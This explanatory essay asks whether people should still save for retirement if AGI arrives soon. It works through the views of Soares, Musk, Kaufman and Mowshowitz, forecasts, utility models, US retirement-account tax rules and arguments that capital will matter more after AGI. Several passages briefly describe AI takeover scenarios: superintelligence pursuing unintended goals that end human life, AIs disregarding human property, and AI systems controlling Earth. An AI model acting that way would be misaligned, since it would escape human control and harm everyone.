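# Should you still save for retirement if AGI may come soon?

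## Why do some people say saving for retirement is now pointless?

Saving for retirement lets people set aside money while they are earning and spend it after they stop. Economists call this consumption smoothing, which means saving or borrowing to shift spending from richer periods of life to poorer ones. In the United States, the usual retirement account is the 401(k), a workplace account with tax advantages. Employers often contribute to it, and there is usually a penalty for withdrawing money before age 59½.

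The standard advice is to start young, because returns compound. If $1,000 earns 5% a year after inflation, it grows to about $2,650 over twenty years and about $7,000 over forty. Most of a young saver's gain therefore comes in the later decades, and saving for it only makes sense to someone who expects those decades to look roughly like the present.

Some people no longer expect that, because they think artificial general intelligence (AGI) may come soon. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do. Superintelligence is AI that goes well beyond that level. People who think AGI will probably arrive within about ten years have "short timelines".

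The view that superintelligence may arrive soon is no longer fringe. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who invented the standard method of training AI on human ratings and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed. A week later Christiano gave estimates to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who summarised them in *Paul Christiano* (2026) as a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano put the risk of a takeover over the same year nearer 10% than 1%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.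 His views had shifted partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

These estimates are Christiano's alone, and he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. But they concern the 2020s, decades before a 30-year-old who plans to retire at 67 would start drawing on their savings in the 2060s.

### The argument in four steps

Written out as premises, the case against saving goes like this:

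1. Superintelligence will probably arrive within twenty years, and perhaps much sooner.
2. If it goes badly, it kills everyone, and nobody ever spends their savings.
3. If it goes well, life becomes so rich for everybody that a dollar saved today adds almost nothing.
4. So money that a person puts away for longer than twenty years returns almost nothing.

Premise 2 needs little explanation. Premise 3 needs more, because it runs together two different ideas of what riches would do to a dollar.

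One idea is that goods become very cheap, and the other is that incomes become very high. The extra well-being from one more dollar, which economists call marginal utility, falls as a person gets richer. A common model treats well-being as the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. Suppose that in a given year someone draws *S* from savings, has other income *Y*, and faces a price level *P*. They consume (*Y* + *S*)/*P*, so their well-being is ln(*Y* + *S*) − ln *P*, and one more dollar of savings adds 1/(*Y* + *S*) to it.

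*P* drops out because cheaper goods let each dollar buy more but make each purchase matter less, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. A large *Y* is what makes the saved dollar unimportant. If *Y* is zero, the person has only savings to live on, however cheap things are.

So cheap goods alone do not make saving pointless, unless people run out of things worth buying. Some people who make the argument think happiness stops rising past a certain income, and if so, low enough prices would bring everyone to that point. On the logarithmic model, happiness keeps rising with income, so premise 3 holds only if everyone receives a large income, or free goods, whether or not they own anything. Whether that happens depends on politics and distribution as much as on technology.

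Premises 2 and 3 have little to do with each other. Someone can be certain that AI won't kill anyone and still accept premise 3, or think universal riches are a fantasy and still accept premise 2. The two best-known people who say they have no use for retirement saving take these opposite positions.

### Soares and Musk

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has long worked on making advanced AI behave as its makers intend. "I do not save for retirement right now," he said on a podcast in the autumn of 2026, as Gioino reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). He still has a 401(k) from his time as an engineer at Google but hasn't added to it in ten years. He left Google in 2014, and US plans generally don't take contributions from former employees, so his statement about saving in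 general is better evidence of his view. Asked whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years, he said it looked to him like more than 50% "that we don't have a decade".

Soares is worried about extinction rather than unemployment, and told the interviewer, "I'm an AI kills all humans guy." He gives his reasons in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that a superintelligence built with today's methods would develop goals that nobody intended, and would almost certainly end human life in pursuing them. Soares compares his confidence to predicting a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, where he is sure who will win but much less sure which piece will give checkmate.

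Soares does not think the outcome is inevitable, and he says he does everything he can to stop it, which is slightly at odds with having no pension. His figure of "more than 50%" leaves room for a large chance that humanity is still here in ten years, and if his work succeeds, he may well grow old. His forecast alone might mean that saving is worth perhaps half what it was. To conclude that saving is pointless, he would need some further view about the futures in which people survive.

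Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, thinks AI will produce so much that people won't need retirement savings. "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," he said on a podcast in January 2026. "It won't matter." *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the predictions behind his view. He expects AI to exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and humanoid robots to eventually outnumber people. He says AI can already do perhaps half or more of the jobs that don't involve "shaping atoms", and that white-collar work will go first. He predicts that output will then grow so much that everyone gets a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income", and that within five years everyone will have better medical care than anyone can get today. He has also doubted whether money would survive. Without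 scarce resources, he said in a remark quoted by To Vima, "it's not clear what purpose money has".

Musk's universal income supplies the missing piece of premise 3, the large *Y* that would make private savings unimportant. But he gives no reason to expect it. Even if robots make plenty of everything, people will receive it only if they own the robots, or if someone taxes the owners or gives the output away. Musk also warns that a high universal income could come with social unrest and a crisis of meaning, and he concedes that he is "more optimistic" than most. He is the world's richest man, so if he is wrong, he will suffer less than anyone who took his advice.

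The economist Allison Schrager objected to this argument in Advisor Perspectives (2026), though she is optimistic about AI. She thinks it may well make Americans richer, healthier and more productive, and says she has bet on it through the shares in her index fund. But she does not think AI can suspend the basic laws of economics. One outcome she considers both good and probable is that AI raises productivity as earlier inventions did. People would then be richer but would still have to pay for their old age.

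### How many people have actually stopped?

Nobody seems to know, and what evidence there is consists mostly of anecdotes.

People have been saying this for some years. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) described people who had come to see college savings and 401(k)s as pointless. It opened with Joshua Clymer, a Columbia student who had taken a gap year and saw a high chance that AI would replace most jobs within twenty years. In a story from London, an AI safety researcher said at a party in 2022 that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it. This is one person's memory of another person's remark about his colleagues, and even those colleagues still contributed the minimum. Other people in the same circles say they still pay into their pensions.

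In November 2026, Annapurna (2026) asked users of LessWrong, an internet forum where people have argued about AI risk for well over a decade, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* The post asked whether the recent shift to shorter timelines had led anyone to save less, work less or start on their bucket list. If giving up on retirement saving were common anywhere, it should be common there. The first two people to reply thought it was a bad idea, and one of them was trying to be more careful with money than before because they expected things to get weird soon.

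Two replies are too few to show how common this view is. The closest thing to a count is Business Insider's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*, which polled roughly 200 readers about the kind of future Musk describes. About 6% said they would stop saving because of it, and about 94% said they would stick to their plans. The 6% is about a dozen people who chose to answer, and they were saying what they would do, not what they had done. The poll is decent evidence that the idea is unpopular with ordinary readers of business news, but it provides no evidence about AI researchers, who have the strongest reasons to act on it.

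Larger surveys measure a different worry. According to Fore (2026), in *Just a few years into working*, 51% of the youngest workers in a survey by the pension provider TIAA feared that AI would shrink their nest egg, but people with that fear still want the nest egg. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) questioned a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 household heads in December 2024 and again in December 2025. It found that more US workers expected to save less in the coming year, and linked this to a sharp rise in fear of losing a job to AI. But workers who expect to lose their wages expect to have less to put away, even though they may think that saving matters more than ever. A fall in saving would therefore not show that people had accepted the argument above.

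### Where the argument breaks

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, even if every one of them is true.

Premise 1 is that superintelligence will *probably* arrive within twenty years, but the conclusion is stated as if its arrival were certain. The more careful of the two people who answered Annapurna used a much gloomier forecast than most to argue that someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because they would then have their whole life ahead of them.

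Premises 2 and 3 cover only two of the possible outcomes once superintelligence exists. The other reply on LessWrong raised another, a "permanent underclass". The fear is that once machines do the work, people who own nothing will have no way to improve their position by working. Anyone who expects that has a reason to keep their savings.

The two gaps add up. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving within twenty years. If it does arrive, they put 40% on everyone dying, 40% on everyone becoming rich and 20% on something else. Savings stay useful in the 20% of cases where it doesn't arrive and in the "something else" cases, which add another 16% (20% of 80%). That gives savings a 36% chance of being useful, even for someone who thinks superintelligence will probably arrive and will most likely bring either death or riches for all. How much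 they should save is a harder question, but the answer is not obviously zero.

The argument also doesn't apply to many of the people who save most. A 55-year-old may retire in ten or twelve years, which could be well before superintelligence arrives, since premise 1 allows twenty years for that.

With the gaps filled in, there are four outcomes to consider instead of two:

| Outcome | What happens | What savings do |
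|---|---|---|
| Doom | AI kills everyone | Nothing; nobody spends them |
| Abundance | AI makes goods so cheap, or incomes so high, that private wealth hardly matters | Almost nothing |
| Ordinary future | A person reaches old age in an economy where money works much as it does now | What they have always done |
| Capital-dependent future | People survive and money still matters, but wages have collapsed and income comes mainly from what one owns | Possibly more than ever |

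These outcomes are not entirely distinct. Christiano uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems control Earth and no human could stop them, as Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026). Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process, though not necessarily everyone. Survivors' property titles might or might not still be honored, so it would be rash to rely on them for retirement. The outcomes can also follow one another. Someone might lose their job to AI in 2032, live off investments for eight years, and only then receive the universal income that Musk promises, if it comes at all.

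## How much should the chance of AGI change what a person saves?

In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, advised people frightened by the technology to keep saving most of what they would if AI were not a concern. He gave this advice even though he believes that AGI, if it came soon, would very likely wipe out everything of value, which gives him more reason than most to tell people to spend their money. He preferred to call saving building up assets, because assets are useful whether or not their owner ever retires.

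Mowshowitz's main argument was that people who save less can spend more now, but the extra spending soon brings diminishing returns. He thought that even the shortest forecasts he had seen left enough time for that to happen.

A commenter on LessWrong gave the example of a woman who has $5 million in savings and future pay to last her fifty years, and plans to spend $100,000 a year. She then learns that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five years. If her well-being follows the logarithm of her spending, and interest rates are zero, her best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that. The change is worth about as much to her as spending 3% more every year. If she instead spends $550,000 a year at first and $50,000 a year later, she is worse off on average than if she had ignored the news. On the best plan she enters year six with only 9%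 less money than she originally intended, because the extra spending lasts just five years and she may need the rest of her money for another forty-five.

Mowshowitz later wrote that the core of his advice still seemed true, but that he no longer endorsed every detail and it needed updating for 2025. lennxa's *P(doom) vs P(permanent underclass)* quotes a remark he made after that, telling people to worry about their place in the economic order "if transformational AI does not arrive soon", and less about how they would rank against others if AI went well. Ordinary savings help most in the first case.

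### Savings are useful before retirement

Several people who replied to arguments like these pointed out that savings also give people freedom. Someone with short timelines might want enough money to quit their job and work on AI safety for a few years, or to pay somebody else to do it. Someone in a well-paid but exhausting career might burn out and need to take a job that pays less. Another commenter noted that the usual advice to save six months' expenses assumes a normal job market, and that six months could be too short if AI displaced office workers across the whole economy at once. Benjamin Todd, of the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, included "save more money" in his advice on the Future of Life Institute podcast.

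All these uses could come up within a few years, so doom or abundance in the 2040s would not make the money useless.

### A rule of thumb, and a model to test it

In the online discussion *Rational retirement plans*, a commenter complained that Mowshowitz had not explained which futures make savings useful, or how likely they are. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* (Denkenberger, 2025) proposed a numerical rule based on "transformative AI", the economists' term for AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A saver estimates the chance that transformative AI will *not* have arrived by the time they plan to retire. If that chance is 40%, they save 40% of what they would otherwise have saved.

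Denkenberger offered this as a rough draft. His first calculations suggested saving somewhat more, and he made exceptions for people whose jobs AI may soon automate and for people whose employers match their contributions generously.

The rule treats savings as worthless in every future with transformative AI, although Denkenberger accepts that governments might then provide no basic income, or too little. A better number is *p*, the chance that savings will matter, counting futures with and without transformative AI. In the example at the end of the previous section, there was a 20% chance that superintelligence would not arrive, but a 36% chance that savings would be useful.

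The rule also assumes that saving should fall in step with the probability. The following model is only an illustration, but it shows when that is roughly right. A person earns *Y* while working, saves *S* of it, and has no other income in retirement. Savings grow by a factor *R*. With logarithmic well-being, the person wants to maximise

ln(*Y* − *S*) + *p* · ln(*RS*).

An extra dollar of spending now adds 1/(*Y* − *S*), and an extra dollar of saving adds *p*/*S*. The best plan makes these equal, which gives

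*S* = *pY*/(1 + *p*).

So the person saves half their income if savings are certain to matter, a third if *p* is 50%, and a sixth if *p* is 20%. The return *R* cancels out, for the same reason the price level did in the previous section.

Saving falls more slowly than *p* does, because each cut leaves a person with more to spend now and less later, and both changes make the next cut less worthwhile. Under the rule, someone who earns $100,000 and puts *p* at 50% would cut their saving from $50,000 to $25,000, leaving $75,000 to spend. Another dollar of spending would then add 1/75,000, while another dollar of saving would add 0.5/25,000, or 1/50,000. The saved dollar would be worth more, so they would have cut too far and should save about $33,000.

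Hardly anyone saves half their income. The model's figure is that high because it gives retirement as much weight as working life. If retirement has a fifth of the weight of working life, the person saves a sixth of their income when *p* is 100% and an eleventh when it is 50%. An eleventh is 55% of the normal amount, which is close to what the rule recommends. So the rule is a decent approximation for people who normally save about 15% of their pay, and it is inaccurate mainly for very heavy savers.

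A state pension makes a bigger difference. If it pays *B*, and savings earn no return, the best amount to save becomes (*pY* − *B*)/(1 + *p*), or nothing if that is negative. The best amount also depends on the utility function. In the logarithmic model, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of their next dollar. For a more cautious saver, it might cut that value to a quarter, which gives them more reason to avoid a poor old age. The table shows saving as a share of income in each case, again with retirement weighted equally.

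| Chance that savings matter | Denkenberger's rule, no pension | Model, no pension | Model, pension worth 20% of pay | Model, cautious saver, no pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 20% | 41% |
| 20% | 10% | 17% | 0% | 31% |

With the pension, someone who puts *p* at 20% should save nothing. So Soares could defend having stopped saving if he thought his savings had only a 20% chance of mattering and expected Social Security to pay out in the futures where they did. Without a pension, saving nothing is never optimal in the logarithmic model, because a retirement with no income is treated as infinitely bad.

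### What number should *p* be?

Judging by how they expect AI to affect growth, most economists would put the chance that the economy stays roughly normal close to 100%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent track records and members of the public. The median respondent in every group, including the AI company employees, expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, slightly faster than the 2% in typical official and private forecasts.

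The economists took the technology seriously. In its summary of the paper, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reports that they gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms every software engineer, runs companies as well as a competent chief executive and controls robots that can do nearly any household or factory task. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected the economy to grow only 3.5% a year by 2050. The share of people in the labor force would fall to 55%, from 62.6% in 2025. The richest tenth would own 80% of the wealth, a share last seen in the United States in 1939. A pension fund would still provide retirement income in such an economy.

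There are reasons to doubt that *p* is so high. The headline forecasts concern growth and jobs, not whether savings will keep their value, and the median doesn't show that some respondents worried about extinction or social collapse. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports that the researchers suspect respondents relied too heavily on the historical data on their screens. The researchers also stopped collecting answers in February 2026, months before the mathematical results that helped to change Christiano's mind. 3.5% seems a modest growth rate for a world where robots can do almost everything faster than people. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* puts the AI experts' figure for the same scenario in 2050 at 5.3%.

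Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. For somebody saving over several decades, what happens to money after AGI also matters more than the date it arrives. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from late 2023, three specialists estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, gave a median of four years, Ajeya Cotra thirteen and Ege Erdil forty. Even on Erdil's forecast, a 27-year-old who planned to retire in forty years would have had to halve their saving if they followed Denkenberger's rule and counted this as transformative AI.

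In early 2024 Kokotajlo gave a fuller forecast in a discussion of retirement accounts. He put a 15% chance on AGI arriving in 2024, 15% on 2025 and 15% on 2026, with smaller chances for later years, for a total of 78% by the end of 2035. AGI did not arrive in 2024 or 2025. He had given that outcome a 70% chance, so it hardly refutes his forecast, but by November 2025 his median had moved to the 2030s, according to the biographical article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

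Another participant in the same discussion thought that someone who stopped saving because of a forecast like that would lose little if it proved wrong, because people can always resume and will know much more about AI in five or ten years. Suppose someone plans to save a fixed sum every year from 30 to 67, earning 5% a year after inflation. If they skip the first five years, they retire with 26% less unless they save 35% more in every remaining year. A well-paid programmer could probably manage that, but someone on an average wage might not.

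### Is a retirement account a trap?

Some people who expect AGI soon save but avoid retirement accounts so that they can get at the money quickly. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who now works on detecting engineered pandemics, argued that this is often a mistake. He thought even strong optimists and pessimists about AI were likely enough to want money in old age that they should plan for it.

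Kaufman was mainly defending the Roth 401(k). Workers pay income tax on their contributions but no tax on the growth if they wait until age 59½ to withdraw it. He noted that they can move the money to a Roth IRA, a personal account, and withdraw their contributions from there without tax or penalty. Retirement accounts also get some protection from creditors, and most means tests ignore them. That could help someone who loses their job to AI and needs government support that goes only to people without assets.

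The main objection was about the gains. Kaufman wrote that after five years people could withdraw those tax-free too, for example through a schedule of equal payments. A commenter correctly replied that such payments avoid the penalty but not the income tax, and that the schedule spreads them over the owner's whole life expectancy. Before 59½, US law exempts Roth gains from tax only in a few cases, such as disability or, within limits, a first home. A saver in the top federal bracket would lose 47% of any other gains they withdrew early (37% income tax plus the 10% penalty), compared with 23.8% in an ordinary investment account.

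The commenter preferred a pre-tax 401(k), where workers pay income tax when they withdraw the money instead of when they contribute it. After leaving the employer, they can convert the money to a Roth IRA, pay the tax then, and withdraw the converted sum without penalty five years later, which works well if they have five years' warning of AGI.

Kaufman answered with an example in which $100,000 of pay doubles, then grows by another 30%, and the saver takes out $152,000 before age 59½. He concluded that the Roth was only slightly worse than an ordinary account. But he charged capital gains tax on everything the saver sold from the ordinary account, although the tax applies only to the profit. With that corrected, the saver would have about $46,000 left with a converted pre-tax account, $30,000 with an ordinary account or $6,000 with a Roth. The Roth is therefore a poor choice for someone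 who expects to need the money early.

Mowshowitz made a bolder claim, that it doesn't take many years for the expected tax advantages to exceed the 10% penalty. For a pre-tax account, it takes 31 years if investments grow 7% a year, income is taxed at 24% both now and at withdrawal, capital gains are taxed at 15%, and there is no employer match. If a dollar of pay grows by a factor *g*, someone who empties the pre-tax account early keeps 0.66*g* after income tax and the penalty. In an ordinary account, they invest 76 cents after tax and pay 15% of the profit when they sell, which leaves 0.646*g* + 0.114. The pre-tax account catches up when *g* reaches 8.14, in year 31.

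So on these assumptions, the claim is wrong for someone who is sure to empty the account early. But the calculation makes the ordinary account look better than it is, because it leaves out the yearly tax on dividends. If dividends supply 1.5 points of the 7% growth and the saver pays 15% tax on them each year, the wait falls to about 21 years, which is still a long time. State taxes would also change the figures.

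But Mowshowitz was talking about expected value, and most savers are not sure they will empty the account early. In the simpler version, without dividends, someone who empties the pre-tax account after ten years ends up with about 6% less than in an ordinary account, while someone who waits 35 years and retires normally ends up with about 16% more. Ignoring futures in which nobody spends the money, the pre-tax account is the better bet unless the chance of emptying it at ten years is above roughly 70%.

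An employer match makes saving for retirement worthwhile even if AGI comes soon. If the employer adds 50 cents to each dollar and the match has vested (so the worker keeps it after leaving), the worker can withdraw the money on the first day, pay the tax and the early withdrawal penalty, and still come out ahead. A worker without a match can also come out ahead by withdrawing in a year when their income tax rate is 12%, perhaps because they have lost their job to AI.

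Getting retirement savings out early is a bigger problem than Mowshowitz suggested when he thought that emptying an account would take about a week. US rules generally let people under 59½ take money from a current employer's plan only through loans or hardship withdrawals, so they may have to leave their job to empty it. Those who leave in or after the year they turn 55 avoid the early-withdrawal penalty on that employer's plan.

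Kaufman has since changed his mind about his own contributions. In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), he was still saving for retirement because he thought his personal choices would matter most if AI turned out to be no big deal. He reasoned that they would make little difference if everyone ended up rich or dead. This is not quite right about saving, because even if everyone dies, the money people spend beforehand does them some good.

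By May 2026, when he wrote *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman thought his family should stop contributing to retirement savings and give the money away, mainly to help the arrival of powerful AI go well. For 2028, he estimated about a 10% chance of disaster, a 10% chance of a very good future and a 35% chance of a strange one that was neither, which leaves 45% for a world that has not changed substantially. But he also calculated that his family could pay off their house and still have about $1 million, enough with their rental income for roughly $100,000 a year before tax. In the model above, existing savings have the same effect as a pension, and large enough savings reduce the best amount of new saving to zero. A 30-year-old renter with no savings could agree with all of Kaufman's probabilities and still need to save.

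## Would savings matter more after AGI, not less?

Some people who expect AGI soon disagree with Soares and Musk, and argue that anyone who can save should do it now. They think that once machines do nearly all the work, wages will be worth little and people will live on what they own.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a blog post by L Rudolf L (2024), argues that money is hard to turn into results today because results depend on talented people, who are scarce, hard to recognise and often unwilling to be bought. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX still beat it easily. AI that can replace workers would remove this difficulty, because anyone who could pay for the computers could run copies of the best researcher. In the essay, "capital" includes those computers, along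 with factories, software and the money to buy them.

The same change takes away most people's bargaining power. Since the industrial revolution, governments have had selfish reasons to educate their citizens and let them prosper, because a strong state needed skilled workers. If AI runs the economy and the army, those reasons disappear, and a universal income depends on the goodwill of whoever is in charge. Talent also stops helping people move up, since an investor can have AI run hundreds of startups without looking for a founder. L Rudolf L thinks politics is unlikely to reduce the inequality. The essay cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which found that large reductions had always followed total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. What people own at the transition would therefore permanently determine their position and their children's.

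Many readers took this as advice to get rich. L Rudolf L later added a note saying the main point was about power and incentives, and told one critic, "I'm not really interested in whether someone should save or not for AGI." The essay does say that AI raises the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years, but also that its author would be sad if anyone took a job in quantitative finance because of it.

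The essay gives people little reason to save for old age. Its best case is a society like Norway, but richer, more unequal and more static, with AI in place of oil. Someone with no savings would live well there but have no influence. Their universal income would be large, so another dollar of savings would add almost nothing to their well-being, even if it improved their rank. Savings become more important for retirement only if that income is missing, too small or late.

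### Kokotajlo's reply

In a reply beneath the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to suppose that people would still use money after AGI. But he thought saving money now to spend it then was a bad strategy.

He doubted that savings from before AGI would keep their value to the saver afterwards. A central planner might run the economy without money, or humans might lose control of the AIs. The people in control might redistribute wealth equally, or they might give it to their favorites, in which case good relations with the leaders of the AGI project would matter more than savings. The saver might also die in a war between the United States and China over AGI.

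Even if all savings survived the transition to AGI, Kokotajlo expected each dollar to do its owner less good afterward. Growth might be so great that a planet would cost what a house costs now. Living in a cheap apartment to save half your income is a sacrifice, but someone with half a planet and superintelligent servants would gain little from owning the other half. He also thought money could do more to shape the future if people spent it before AGI. He guessed that only billions of dollars were competing to influence AGI, while people were saving something like a hundred trillion that they could spend later.

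One commenter tested that last claim with rough numbers. A million dollars is two billionths of the world's $500 trillion of wealth, but it might buy ten times that share of influence over the long-run future because few other people would be spending money on it. An extra $10 billion for AI safety now might cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, so $1 million would cut it by one in a million. The commenter concluded that giving now was about a hundred times better than saving the money, though these figures give about fifty. The commenter added that other reasonable assumptions could reverse the result. The comparison supports Kokotajlo on charity, but it doesn't cover saving for one's own retirement.

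Someone else suggested that money might buy a longer life. Kokotajlo agreed that if lifespan depended on wealth and people valued each extra year about equally, a second half-planet would be much more valuable.

His point about planets is also a poor argument for saving nothing. If a small holding buys everything a person wants, the first few thousand dollars of savings are extremely valuable and only the rest is unnecessary. That is a reason to save a little, unless people will be given planets for free.

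In a 2026 debate on LessWrong, a commenter objected to a post that had advised people in their thirties or younger that they would usually do better to spend a dollar today than to keep it until after 2050. The commenter argued that $1,000 might become $1 million by 2040, and that the amount people had invested when growth took off might determine what fraction of the cosmos they controlled. That growth would require a return of about 64% a year for fourteen years, which the commenter thought possible but far from certain.

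The post's author replied that this future would require a very specific level of inequality. Power would have to be concentrated enough to shut billions of people out forever, but not so concentrated that the biggest shareholders could dispossess someone who invested $7,500 in Nvidia instead of taking a trip to Italy. The author also doubted that investing $300,000 rather than $100,000 would measurably change what a person could own outside the solar system.

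That seems right about galaxies, because if the whole market grows a thousandfold, someone who owned a billionth of it still owns a billionth. But another commenter argued that although most people can't save enough before AGI to live on forever, savings would help them last longer, especially in countries that have no big AI companies to tax. Someone who spends $30,000 a year could live on $300,000 for ten years even if it earned nothing, and a universal income could arrive by then.

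### Who would own the machines?

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the argument a firmer economic basis in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). Thomas Piketty had argued that wealth keeps concentrating unless governments redistribute it or a disaster destroys it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. If robots could swing the hammers, accumulating capital would no longer lower returns and raise wages, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

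By Trammell and Patel's figures, the richest tenth of American households hold 93% of the public shares that households own, and the poorest half hold 1%. Poorer people's wealth is mostly in their homes, which don't help build robots. They advise anyone who wants a noticeable share of the future to start early, get into private AI companies and take unusual risks, adding that "you will probably go bust". That advice is for people who care about their rank, and it would be terrible for someone who wants to be sure of affording food at 75.

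Labor's *share* of income is also a poor guide to whether a person will need savings. If it fell from 60% to 6% while output grew a hundredfold, total wages would be ten times higher. Trammell and Patel themselves added a note saying that wages could be very high under full automation as they define it. The capital-dependent future, in which wages collapse, also assumes that employers can replace people for less than people need to live on.

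The economist Brian Albrecht disputes even that labor's share of income would fall to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right* (2026), he points out that this requires either that machines replace people perfectly at every task or that capital grows forever without its returns falling too low to reward saving. Land or energy could run short, and fast progress raises the return investors need by making last year's chips obsolete. He thinks capital's share could plausibly rise to 60% or 70% and stop there.

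In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the mathematics but disputes two of Trammell and Patel's assumptions. They assume that humans will go on owning most of the capital and that others will respect their claims, however large. Mowshowitz does not expect either to hold. He thinks that if the law lets AIs own property, they will be the best investors and end up with nearly everything. He also sees no reason why anyone would respect humans' property rights if humans have no economic or military power.

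*On Owning Galaxies* argues that an AI with its own goals would ignore human property, and that an AI that truly cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in the comments that AIs might instead simply follow their companies' written rules, which tell them to obey the law. Money could then stay valuable, because politicians and business leaders would have a stake in the existing order and nobody would have time to replace it. But he thinks it unlikely that a few oligarchs will capture everything. In his post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he calls this outcome a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty, and thinks people would be fine even then, because some of the oligarchs would be generous.

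L Rudolf L calculated that if American billionaires gave away 1% of their wealth, that wealth would have to grow roughly 70,000-fold before the gift came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. So charity could support everyone after explosive economic growth, but not in the first years of mass unemployment.

Savings are most likely to matter in the early years after AGI. They could help people through a bad decade if wages fell before governments responded, while courts and brokers still worked as they do now. That scenario assumes much less than a permanent aristocracy of shareholders, which would require property rights to survive everything superintelligence does to the world.

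### A race to save

If many people expected their gains from AI to depend on how much they owned, they would compete to own more. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, modelled this competition in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025).

On the day transformative AI arrives in the model, AI workers replace all human ones, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% a year to 30%. The total amount of labor stays the same, but the wages now go to whoever controls the AI workers. If a household has wealth *k* and the average household has *K*, its allocation of AI labor is proportional to

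(*k*/*K*)^λ.

The number λ measures how much a household's allocation of AI labor depends on its wealth. When λ is 0, every household gets an equal allocation, which exactly replaces its old wages. When λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labor.

When λ is above 0, owning capital brings its usual return plus a claim on future wages. Bonds carry no such claim, so people will hold them only if they pay more interest. The extra interest depends on when people expect the AI to arrive. Maresca took dates from both Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a higher probability to the next few years.

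| | One-year rate, Cotra's dates | One-year rate, Metaculus dates |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth doesn't count (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| AI labor proportional to wealth (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| Wealth counts far more (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 18.51% |

Households at first save around 80% of what the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. When λ is 0, they instead run down their capital for the first five to twelve years, because they expect growth to make them rich anyway. So the same forecast of AI can make people save far more or far less, depending on λ, which the model assumes and cannot estimate. Maresca thinks λ is probably 1 or higher, since the richest are best placed to get control of AI.

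The results also depend on every household sharing the same forecast, and on nobody expecting extinction or a tax that spreads the gains. All households start equally rich, so they all save the same amount and nobody gets ahead. They would be better off if they could agree to stop competing. But someone who saved more to get ahead while most people didn't would gain.

If λ is high, meaning control of AI is close to winner-take-all, small savers cannot buy much of it. The median American household has roughly a fifth of average wealth. A household with that much would get a fifth of the average allocation if λ is 1, but at most 1/625 of the average if λ is 4. Even if it doubled its wealth, it would still get less than 3% of the average when λ is 4.

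### AI shares as insurance

Someone who fears losing their wages to AI might buy shares in AI companies, which should do well if that happens. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) asks how this motive affects share prices. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied the outline and preface, and AI agents wrote nearly all the rest. Chen says one of their results, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as written, but the pricing model doesn't rely on it.

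Each year in the model there is a small chance of a "singularity", in which total consumption rises by half but the typical investor's share of it halves. The investor then has 25% less to spend, while the dividends of AI companies more than triple. An extra dollar is worth about three times as much to the investor after that loss, so they will pay a lot for shares that do well in a singularity. If the yearly chance is 1%, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times. If there is also a 20% chance that the singularity kills everyone, these multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because investors might not be alive to receive the dividends.

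Investors pay for this insurance in every year without a singularity, because at the higher prices AI shares return about four percentage points less than other shares. The model assumes the size of the investor's loss, so it can explain why people might pay extra for AI shares but not how many they should hold.

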